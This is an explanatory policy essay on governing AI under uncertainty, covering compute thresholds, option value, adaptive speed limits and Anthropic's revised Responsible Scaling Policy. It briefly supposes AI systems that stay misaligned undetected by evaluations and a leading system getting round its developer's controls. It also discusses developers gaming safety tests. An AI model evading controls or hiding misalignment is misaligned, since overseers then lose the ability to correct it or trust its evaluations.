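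By this standard, much of what people watch in AI is not very useful. At a workshop in July 2025, three people from the teams behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The joint essay they later helped write, which Asterisk published that November, therefore lists things that either side could see without changing its mind.

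| Signpost | What both camps expected | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could outscore experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | AI has largely solved many tests that were hard in 2025 |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still fail at simple ones, such as booking a flight, in 2029 | The best models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy |
| New science | AI will not make discoveries independently by early 2029 | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics |
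| AI research | Automating part of it speeds up progress, but not dramatically | AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research |
| Jobs | People will still do most work in early 2029 | US unemployment was 4.0% in November |

Both camps expected the impressive benchmark results, but they disagree about what the results mean. *AI 2027* treats some of the tests as evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can do very well on a programming test without being able to replace a programmer.

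Reliability doesn't yet distinguish the two views either. *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of easy questions that Google researchers published in November 2026, found that the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right repeatedly, and on close variants of each question, they averaged 86%. Both camps had said AI might still fail this way, but the *AI 2027* team expects a solution within about ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

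The mathematical discoveries came sooner than either camp expected, but they are weak evidence about the normal-technology view's core claim, that AI changes society slowly. Employment and growth are better tests of that claim, but they change late. Stanford researchers found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Growth can also give a false early signal. The economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, which would have happened whether or not AI made anyone more productive. A government that waited for unemployment to jump would probably get very little of the benefit of changing course.

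The most informative signpost is how much AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because the two camps disagree about whether self-improvement would lead to a sharp acceleration. But this may become clear only when nearly all the research is automated. Suppose AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Automating half the work would double the pace of research, automating 90% would make it ten times as fast, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes with the last few percent, so a modest speedup at 50% is weak evidence of what would happen at 99%. The absence of strong AGI in 2028 wouldn't settle the disagreement either, because the *AI 2027* team's median dates for it ranged from 2030 to 2035.

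Tests of whether people can control AI systems are more directly relevant to L, but a pass is weak evidence because both camps expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. A failed test should count for much more.

Officials can decide on licensing without settling which camp is right about AI in general, because the policy depends on narrower facts, such as how many months outsiders need to match a licensed model and how quickly hospitals fix a known flaw. These facts are easier to measure, and each bears on a particular step in the argument for the policy. The two camps also agree that developers should have to report what their systems can do, and that governments should watch for rapid, secret improvement in AI. Without such reports, only the companies could see the signs that officials need to watch for.

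### Triggers that age badly

The triggers lawmakers have adopted for AI mostly measure computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models above 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

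Computing power is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training, so it gives early warning. But its connection with danger weakens over time, in two opposite ways.

As computing gets cheaper, more developers train models that exceed the threshold but are far from the most capable. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Supervisors would then have to divide their attention among many models that are no longer exceptional.

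At the same time, developers learn to get more out of each operation. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in a little over three years by one that takes 10^25, far below California's threshold. Xavier adds that much recent progress comes from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Rules based only on the scale of training will miss some of this progress.

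Raising the threshold solves the first problem and makes the second worse. A regulator who wants to cover the most capable current models could use a relative threshold, such as the ten largest training runs of the past year. A relative threshold doesn't work for a fixed danger like help with bioweapons, which is just as serious when the hundredth developer can provide it. For that, the regulator needs to test for the ability itself. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities and number of users.

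The two laws have different procedures for updating their thresholds. The Commission can change the EU figure itself through a delegated act, without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The EU's quicker procedure has not guaranteed a prompt update. Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to one, although experts and EU governments had urged it and the rules were due to become enforceable within months.

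### What the EU's first revision changed

The AI Act also requires regular reviews, including of its list of banned practices. In July 2026 the EU adopted its first major revision of the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites the review clause in adding a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. "Nudification" apps had spread since the EU passed the original law, and lawmakers responded to the harm only after the apps were in widespread use.

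The same revision delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems had been due to comply in August 2026, 16 months earlier. The EU says the technical standards that companies need and the national bodies that check compliance were not ready.

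The delay happened because the law had a fixed starting date and the preparations took longer than lawmakers had planned for, not because of new evidence about how dangerous these systems are. The Environment Agency had the same problem when it found that planning work on the downstream walls would take 10 to 15 years instead of five, but it learned this early enough to start sooner. The EU could have tied the starting date to the standards instead, but then anyone who could delay the standards could also have delayed the law.

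### Late signals, gamed measures and lobbying

Signals often come late because the harms that matter most are rare. If serious AI accidents happen once every 20 years on average and new systems triple that rate, there is still a 47% chance of no accident in the next five years. Near misses, failed safety tests and attempted attacks are more frequent, so changes in them show up sooner. But some systems may change abruptly without warning. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise* (Hermans, de Winter and colleagues, 2025) recommends investigating whether useful early warnings exist for major instabilities in the climate, and how institutions and the public might respond to them. Nobody has established whether such warnings exist for AI either. If no warning is likely, the only options are to prepare in advance or accept the risk.

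Once a measure has consequences, people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer near a computing threshold can stop training just short of it, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. It can also run a safety test in a way that makes failure unlikely. AI companies that promise to act at thresholds they set themselves have the same temptation.

Gaming does more damage than an equal loss of accuracy in both scenarios, because developers hide bad news but not good news. In the payoff calculation with 60% of the payoff surviving, a signal that is right 60% of the time in both scenarios gives a result of 5.5. If the signal is instead right 90% of the time in G but only 30% in L, because developers conceal evidence that their systems are hard to control, it is still right 60% of the time on average, but the result falls to 2.8, barely better than never switching. Officials should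 therefore check separately how often a signal misses a danger and how often it raises a false alarm. They can also use some measures that developers don't control, such as reports from customers and records from cloud providers.

Lobbying is harder to detect, because those who want a rule changed may also have a good argument. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU's computing threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts also supported revising it, including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers. An outsider who saw only the new threshold couldn't tell which argument had led to the change.

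The Thames plan limits this problem by deciding in advance what reviewers can change. If sea-level projections change, the agency moves the deadlines but keeps the required wall heights, so landowners can argue about when the water will arrive but not about the heights. An AI law could similarly fix the safeguards required for models with a given dangerous ability, and let reviewers change only the test for that ability or the date. It could also require reviewers to publish the evidence for each change and to consider tightening the rule whenever they consider loosening it.

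Making the response automatic would leave even less room for lobbying. Xavier proposes that public bodies adopt if-then rules, under which stricter controls or a suspension start as soon as certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear, and that they review their arrangements every three or six months. But an automatic rule would also take effect when its measure is out of date or somebody has gamed the test. A compromise is to let the trigger start a temporary restriction, of perhaps 90 days, which ends unless officials confirm it and publish their reasons. The restriction is then already in place while a slow government decides whether the alarm is real, and it ends after three months if the alarm is false.

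## Keeping options open: learning, waiting and building capacity

Officials can lift a temporary restriction after a false alarm, but they can't recall a model whose weights are public. An adaptive policy therefore works only if its first steps leave the later ones available. Economists have a way to work out the value of keeping those options open.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on a wild area. A society can develop the land later if it waits, but it can't get the wilderness back after building. They showed that a project may be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs today, because people may soon learn that the wild land is more valuable than they thought. *Option value* is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

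Companies use the same reasoning for investments they can't reverse. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies it to businesses deciding when to install AI. The option to wait is worth more when the future is more uncertain. Suppose a system costs 100 to install. If next year's version will certainly be worth 110, a company that waits for it gains 10. If it is equally likely to be worth 60 or 160, the average is still 110, but the company will install it only if it is worth 160. It then gains 60 half the time, or 30 on average.

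### What it is worth to know the scenario

In the invented payoff table, Restrict scores −30 under gradual progress (G), +15 under widespread misuse (M) and +40 where systems are hard to control (L). In the same order, Open scores +30, −10 and −50, and Build capacity scores −5, +10 and +10.

If the scenarios are equally likely, the best single policy is Restrict, which averages 8.3. A government that knew the scenario before acting would choose Open in G and Restrict in M and L, for an average of 28.3. Knowing the scenario would therefore raise the average by 20. Decision theorists call this gain the *expected value of perfect information*, and it is the most that research could add to this decision. It also equals Restrict's average regret across the three scenarios, since Restrict's regret is 60 in G and zero in M and L.

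Most research answers only part of the question, and some answers are worth much more than others:

| What the government finds out | Average result | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3 | 0 |
| Whether the scenario is M | 8.3 | 0 |
| Whether the scenario is L | 20 | 11.7 |
| Whether the scenario is G | 28.3 | 20 |

Finding out whether misuse is widespread wouldn't help with this decision, because Restrict is the best choice either way. Officials would gain as much from learning whether the scenario is G as from learning exactly which scenario they are in, because Restrict is best in both of the others. Before paying for a study, they can ask what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing every time, the study won't help with this decision.

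Real studies can also correct the numbers in the table. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that very little research covers how attackers actually use AI, and that the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Such research might show that the +15 for Restrict under misuse should be negative, in which case a different policy would be best. The essay also recommends judging any AI policy partly by its effect on the available evidence. For example, open-weight models let more researchers look for dangers, while proprietary models may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

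### When the first step is hard to undo

A government usually has to act before it knows which scenario it faces. Suppose half of each payoff comes in a first period and half in a second, and the government learns the scenario in between. If its first policy is reversible, it switches to the best policy for that scenario in the second period. Otherwise it has to keep its first policy.

| First step | G has a 60% chance, M and L 20% each: reversible | Irreversible | All equally likely: reversible | Irreversible |
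|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 17.5 | 6 | 9.2 | −10 |
| Restrict | 11 | −7 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| Build capacity | 15 | 1 | 16.7 | 5 |

An official who thinks G is 60% likely can get 15 by starting with Build capacity and then switching. Open gives 6 whether or not the official is allowed to switch later, because published weights can't be recalled. This is a simple example of Arrow and Fisher's result. Opening at once would be best if the official had to choose one policy permanently, or if developers could recall their models.

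With equal odds, starting with Restrict gives 18.3, which is better than starting with Build capacity, if the government can later lift the restriction. If the probability of that is r, Restrict gives 8.3 + 10r, so it is the better start only if r is above 83%. People who want early restrictions therefore have a good reason to support an expiry date.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In this example, the government learns which scenario it is in just by waiting. In practice, people may learn about some dangers only by using the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, note that earlier economic models of regulation included one kind of learning or the other. Society learns by waiting in a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, and through use in a 2025 model by Joshua Gans (not the Gan who wrote the pacing models).

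The distinction matters because adding users reveals some problems sooner but not others. Suppose a flaw shows up once per 10,000 months of use. It takes ten months on average to appear with 1,000 users, and about three days with 100,000. But if a tutoring system harms children's reading in a way that teachers notice only after two years, adding users means more children are harmed before then.

Another invented example shows how the best plan depends on the kind of learning. A technology has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad. Using it at full scale gains 10 a year if it is good and loses 40 a year if it is bad. Nobody can reduce its use once it has spread. The table gives the expected result over two years, assuming one year of the right kind of experience reveals whether the technology is good or bad.

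| Plan | Only use reveals the danger | Time alone reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | −10 | −10 |
| One-tenth scale, then decide | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 7 |

Waiting is the best plan if time alone reveals the danger. If the danger shows up only through use, a government that waits a year learns nothing and still can't justify going ahead. Starting small does fairly well in both cases. It scores 1.7 lower than waiting if the evidence would have arrived anyway, and 5.3 higher if it wouldn't. This advantage disappears if the danger shows up only at a larger scale.

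A trial can also teach an organisation how to use what it later chooses. In Tewari's model, a company can install AI, wait, or run a pilot that builds its skills but earns nothing. The pilot is better than waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make installing it today less attractive, because the company would commit to a system that is soon outdated. The company loses less if it can replace the AI model without rebuilding everything around it.

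The same applies to regulators. An agency that tests a few models now will have trained staff if testing later becomes compulsory. A law whose definitions can be replaced is also less likely to go out of date.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale it back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale makes the gain or loss bigger. The company and a regulator both learn more as the scale increases and as time passes, but the company may learn more than the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society would like, because it either captures an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

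The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much risk it will accept. It can tax the company however it likes, or forbid it to go beyond a certain scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best expected result when the company's knowledge and preferences are as unfavourable as possible.

The rule they find is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given only the information it has. That speed becomes the company's limit, and the company pays no tax as long as it stays within it. The limit rises faster when the evidence is good and stops rising when the evidence is bad. A requirement that companies use 70% of their computing power to serve customers is fixed, but it would become more like an adaptive speed limit if officials adjusted the percentage after each round of safety tests.

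The argument that no other rule can guarantee more has three steps:

1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that path yields.
2. A company that always goes as fast as the limit permits follows exactly that path.
3. A company that goes slower does so because it has found a danger or wants to be able to stop if it finds one. Since it is less cautious than society, a risk that is too high for the company is too high for society as well. Its restraint can therefore only improve the expected result.

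For example, suppose society gains 10 if the technology is good and loses 20 if it is bad, while the company gains 10 or loses 10. Going further is worthwhile for the company if the technology has more than a 50% chance of being good, but for society only if that chance is above 67%. If private tests lower the company's estimate of the chance to 40%, it stops, as society would want, but if they lower it to 60%, it continues when society would prefer it to stop. The speed limit doesn't prevent this mistake, but it keeps the company within the range where going ahead is worthwhile on average, given what the regulator knows.

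Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only this rule among those with the best guarantee is *time-consistent*. By their definition, this means the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another rule would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. The regulator can therefore follow the speed limit without committing to it in advance.

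Other rules can fail this test even if they offer the same guarantee at the start. Suppose a company's tax falls as it gets closer to the limit. The lower tax rewards the company for continuing, even if it has just found a problem. The regulator would later want to remove that reward, and a company that expected the change might alter its behaviour to influence the new rule.

Several assumptions carry these results:

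- *The company slows down only for reasons that society shares.* A real company might neglect a beneficial medical use because it earns little, and press on with something harmful but profitable. The guarantee would then fail.
- *There is only one company.* In a race, rivals might speed up when one developer slows down, so the limit would have to cover all of them.
- *The regulator has a probability that the technology is bad.* The guarantee covers the worst kind of company, not the worst kind of technology. An official who puts the chance of danger at 5% and one who puts it at 50% could both use a speed limit, but they would set very different ones.
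- *The regulator can measure the scale and enforce the limit.* Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor them.

The result still holds if the extra time also lets researchers make a bad technology safe, even if doing so is harder at a larger scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo think a well-known 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. Their point about learning through use is fair, but lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.

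### Programmes that prepare without committing

Management researchers whom Tewari cites warn that the chance to decide later is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act, a limited loss if it doesn't act, and a genuine decision to make when the time comes. A government with no testing staff and no legal authority over AI developers doesn't have an option to regulate them, even if it has avoided regulating too soon.

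Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments create that option by avoiding heavy rules for now while quickly building the information, staff and legal authority to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They assume that AI could cause a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form this would take, that a technology with AI's military uses will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. The last assumption makes the matter urgent, because a government that could create an expert agency in a month could safely wait until it needed one.

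Their proposals include:

- reports from developers to the government, public disclosure of less sensitive information, and later audits
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if no law has been broken
- government testing of models, and support for independent testers
- better security against the theft of model weights
- faster hiring and higher pay for AI experts in government
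- definitions that an agency can update without a new law.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, illustrates the last item. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the $100 million threshold would have taken a new law. For the same reason, Winter and Bullock oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse such a ban quickly.

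The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, since even a 5% chance of improving so important a transition would justify the money. This argument is reasonable as far as money is concerned, but weaker in other respects. Experts and political attention are scarce however large the budget is. And if a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is zero even before counting its cost. Winter and Bullock do say that governments should be wary of measures that could backfire.

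RAND's Rideout strategy applies similar reasoning to conflict between countries. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and developing ways to counter rivals' military uses of AI, so that an attack looks less worthwhile. This could suit many scenarios, but not necessarily all, since a rival may struggle to tell a defensive military programme from preparation for an attack.

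*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, by two other RAND researchers (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), sets out six archetypal strategies that the United States could follow. It concludes with several no-regret steps that could be the foundation of a comprehensive strategy.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute aims at *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. It sorts measures into four groups and describes the first three as no-regret:

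| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets |
| Building the basis for later defences and policies | Research on risks, developer transparency, technical expertise in government |
| Helping whatever AI becomes | Early-warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection, incentives for defenders to use AI |
| Helping if AI is a normal technology, but possibly making a superintelligence harder to control | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one |

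### What the lists have in common

In *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025), Anthropic co-founder Clark also named four kinds of measure he had supported because they were useful whether powerful AI arrived soon or late. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* likewise makes six recommendations for Europe meant to work whichever future unfolds.

| Measure | Winter and Bullock | Knight First Amendment Institute essay | Clark | Centre for Future Generations |
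|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in government | Yes | Yes | – | Yes, at close to industry pay |
| Reports or disclosure by developers | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Independent testing | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Security at AI companies | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Monitoring for early signs of change | – | Early-warning systems | AI's effects on the economy | – |
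| More chips, electricity or computing power | – | – | Yes | Yes |

No measure is on all four lists, though authors who left one out don't necessarily oppose it. Agreement is strongest on expertise in government, followed by measures that produce information. This fits the payoff example, where a government gains from waiting only if it learns something and can then act on it.

Extra computing power, in the last row, is more doubtful. It is useful if the main worry is falling behind economically, but people who want to slow AI down would probably regret it because it could speed up the development they consider dangerous. Clark claimed only that these measures help *regardless of timelines*. They could make sense whether advanced AI arrives early or late, and still do harm if it is hard to control. A no-regret label therefore means little unless its author says which scenarios it covers.

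### Costs and abuses

Measures that produce information have drawbacks too. Winter and Bullock accept that badly designed reporting duties could become a burden, that publishing too much could reveal trade secrets, and that broad whistleblower protection could help employees take those secrets with them. They think good design can keep these problems small. As evidence, they cite a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, which they say would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. That is a very small burden, but officials may not be able to tell from such short reports which scenario they are in.

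Emergency powers are harder to defend as a no-regret policy. The Build capacity row of the payoff table includes them, but Winter and Bullock deliberately leave a large expansion of such powers off their list. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for its negotiating position. But they acknowledge that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency.

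Leaving out these emergency powers also has a downside. In the two-period example with equal odds, suppose the government learns that systems are hard to control but must pass a law before it can restrict them, and the law comes too late. The result of starting with Build capacity then falls from 16.7 to 11.7. Emergency powers would therefore add 5 in this example, but a one-in-ten chance of an abuse that lowers the result by 50 would cancel the gain.

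Critics may say that officials who gain a new capacity are more likely to find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern. They reply that testing, hiring and information-gathering are less open to abuse than emergency powers, and they rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies. They also suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

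Supervision by elected officials is a weak safeguard if those officials are the ones abusing the power. A reader of a July article by Bullock (2026) also thought it would be very difficult to build the expert staff that the strategy needs, because the Supreme Court had just ruled that the Federal Trade Commission was no longer independent of the president. The commission had often acted as the country's technology regulator.

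Flexible rules can also reduce the public's say, because agencies change them with less debate than a legislature would have. Winter and Bullock reply that unprepared governments are more likely to resort to something much less democratic, such as a secret crash programme to build advanced AI. This is a plausible reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify letting agencies skip public consultation.

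### When time is short

Clark's own objection to the four no-regret measures was that they might be too weak. If powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, Clark wrote, they would "almost certainly not" be enough. Clark considered three stronger actions that people might regret if AI took longer:

- *Much tighter security at AI companies.* This would make it harder to steal models, but it would also slow progress and make the work so unpleasant that companies might later abandon it.
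- *Compulsory outside testing before release.* This would add delay and could cause a political backlash like the one over SB 1047.
- *Public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI.* These might persuade officials to act, but they could also give attackers ideas. If the danger didn't appear, people might ignore the next warning.

The first two are fairly easy to reverse, so a government unsure about timing could try them for a limited period. A demonstration, like the publication of a model's weights, can't be undone, because nobody can make an attacker forget what it showed. It is now late 2026, and the MONITOR Act before the Senate would go further than compulsory testing by requiring approval for each release.

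Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough, and that stronger regulation could be necessary if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. They still ask people who want strict rules today to support their preparatory measures in the meantime, because these are more likely to become law. But some of these measures would come too late on a short timeline. For example, a testing agency that takes three years to build is little help against a danger that arrives in one. A government that takes seriously the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon should therefore start with the measures that work fastest, such as reporting requirements and bringing in experts from companies and universities.

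### Whether optionality suits industry

AI companies would presumably welcome a strategy that avoids heavy regulation for now. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview with Bullock, discusses whether the strategy is too convenient for them.

In the July article, Bullock expects capable regulators to benefit companies as well as the public. If rapid progress in AI causes demand for regulation to surge, companies might prefer a government that can write competent, targeted rules. Winter and Bullock also oppose leaving the matter to companies, arguing that for-profit firms put their shareholders first and that voluntary standards can't bind a company that refuses to follow them. They argue that legislatures should start reforming liability law as soon as possible.

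These replies show that the strategy isn't simply deregulation, and a policy can be good for both companies and the public. The more serious worry is that the government will never use its option. While it prepares, companies may grow too large and influential for it to restrict.

In the two-period example with equal odds, starting with Build capacity gives 16.7 if the government can later move in either direction. If it can later open up in G but cannot restrict in M or L, the result falls to 10.8. Starting with Restrict is then better if the government has more than a 25% chance of being able to lift the restriction, down from the 83% threshold before.

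The choice between preparing and restricting therefore depends partly on whether a strict rule or the lack of one is harder to change later. Winter and Bullock argue that regulations tend to outlast their usefulness and that changing course can be difficult and costly. Their critics can answer that an industry with no strict rules also becomes harder to regulate every year. If both are right, the government needs an expiry date for any restriction it adopts now and a way to ensure that it will restrict later if the evidence justifies it.

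## Making staged commitments that are kept

A *staged commitment* is a promise to take a stated step later if a stated condition is met. For example, a government that holds off restricting AI can promise to restrict it if the evidence turns out badly. A staged commitment has five parts, and anyone who later wants to escape it will look for the part that was left vague.

| Part | Example for a licensing law |
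|---|---|
| Condition | A leading AI system gets round its developer's controls |
| Measurement | A government laboratory runs an agreed test on every leading model twice a year |
| Action | Developers need a licence to train anything stronger |
| Who decides | The regulator, within 30 days of the test |
| Consequence of breaking the promise | A court can order the regulator to act |

Staged commitments appeal to people who disagree about the future, because each side expects the branch it favors to apply. The two advisers gave hard-to-control systems (L) a 20% and a 60% chance, and gradual progress (G) the rest. By their own odds, the first valued Open at +14 and the second valued Restrict at +12. Suppose the government promises to wait for a test, then open up if systems are easy to control (+30) or restrict if they aren't (+40). If the test is accurate and waiting doesn't reduce these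 payoffs, the plan is worth +32 to the first adviser and +36 to the second.

But whether the government keeps its promise matters much more to the second adviser. Suppose it might fail to restrict in L. Powerful models would then spread, and the result would be −50, as under Open. If k is the chance that the government keeps its promise, the plan is worth 14 + 18k to the first adviser, which is never worse than Open. It is worth −18 + 54k to the second, who should prefer it to restricting at once only if k is above 56%.

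### When the promise comes due

People make a promise in one situation and have to keep it in another. This can go wrong, as in an invented example where an AI company promises to pause for six months if its model fails a safety test. The company values winning the race at 100, a rival's victory at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. The pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 15%.

When the company makes the promise, its closest rival would need a year to catch up, so the company would still be ahead after a six-month pause. Pausing is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85 and carrying on is worth 70.

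But by the time the model fails the test, the rival may have caught up and have no plans to pause. If the company pauses, the rival wins and runs the same 30% risk, so the expected value to the company is 0.7 × 40 = 28. If the company carries on, it has an even chance of winning, and the expected value is 0.7 × 70 = 49. Keeping the promise would therefore leave the company 21 worse off without reducing the risk.

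The promise could still have been worth making. If a company always kept its word and had an 80% chance of being ahead when the test came, it would expect to do 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 21 = 7.8 better than by never pausing. But if the rival catches up, the company would prefer to break its promise, and everyone can foresee this. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit avoids this problem because the regulator never comes to prefer another rule, but their model has no rivals.

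### If-then commitments at AI companies

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model reached certain capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level.

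The policy also covered what would happen if the safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. OpenAI set "High" and "Critical" levels of risk, and Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels". According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, all three companies firmly promised to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards were missing, and specified who would decide.

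These policies have changed what companies do. Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards in May 2025, after developing filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI planned limits on Astra's cyber skills after the model reached the "Critical" level. But neither step required a company to stop development, and Anthropic describes the cost of its safeguards as reasonable. Anthropic rewrote its policy before any situation had required it to keep the harder promise, to pause while others continued.

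### What version 3 changed

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The table draws on that policy and on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to stop | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready when a model reaches the next level | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
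| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once AI can do an entry-level researcher's job | A strong safety argument, recommended for the whole industry, once AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that aren't binding |

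Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it did not commit to doing so. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still contained the promises that depend on competitors.

Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead applies only while the company believes that lead is significant. In the numerical example, pausing was already in the company's interest in that situation. The promise is therefore easier to believe, but it no longer covers the case that worried people most, in which a company has to choose between safety and keeping up.

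Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- *Rivals might not stop.* If careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".
- *The tests were ambiguous.* Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time laboratory trials finished, stronger models were available.
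- *Governments moved slowly.* Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade them to require safeguards from everyone.
- *Some safeguards were out of reach.* Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

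### Adaptation or a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that down, but that the text read as unconditional.

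Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replies in an Effective Altruism Forum post of the same name that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression.

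The earlier texts partly support both sides. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, allowed it whenever a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Someone who relied on the 2023 text therefore has a stronger complaint than someone who read that footnote.

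Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

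One way to tell adaptation from a broken promise is to ask whether the promise was meant to hold under the circumstances that prompted the change. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport even if it rains, they can reasonably change the plan because a road is closed, but not because it is raining.

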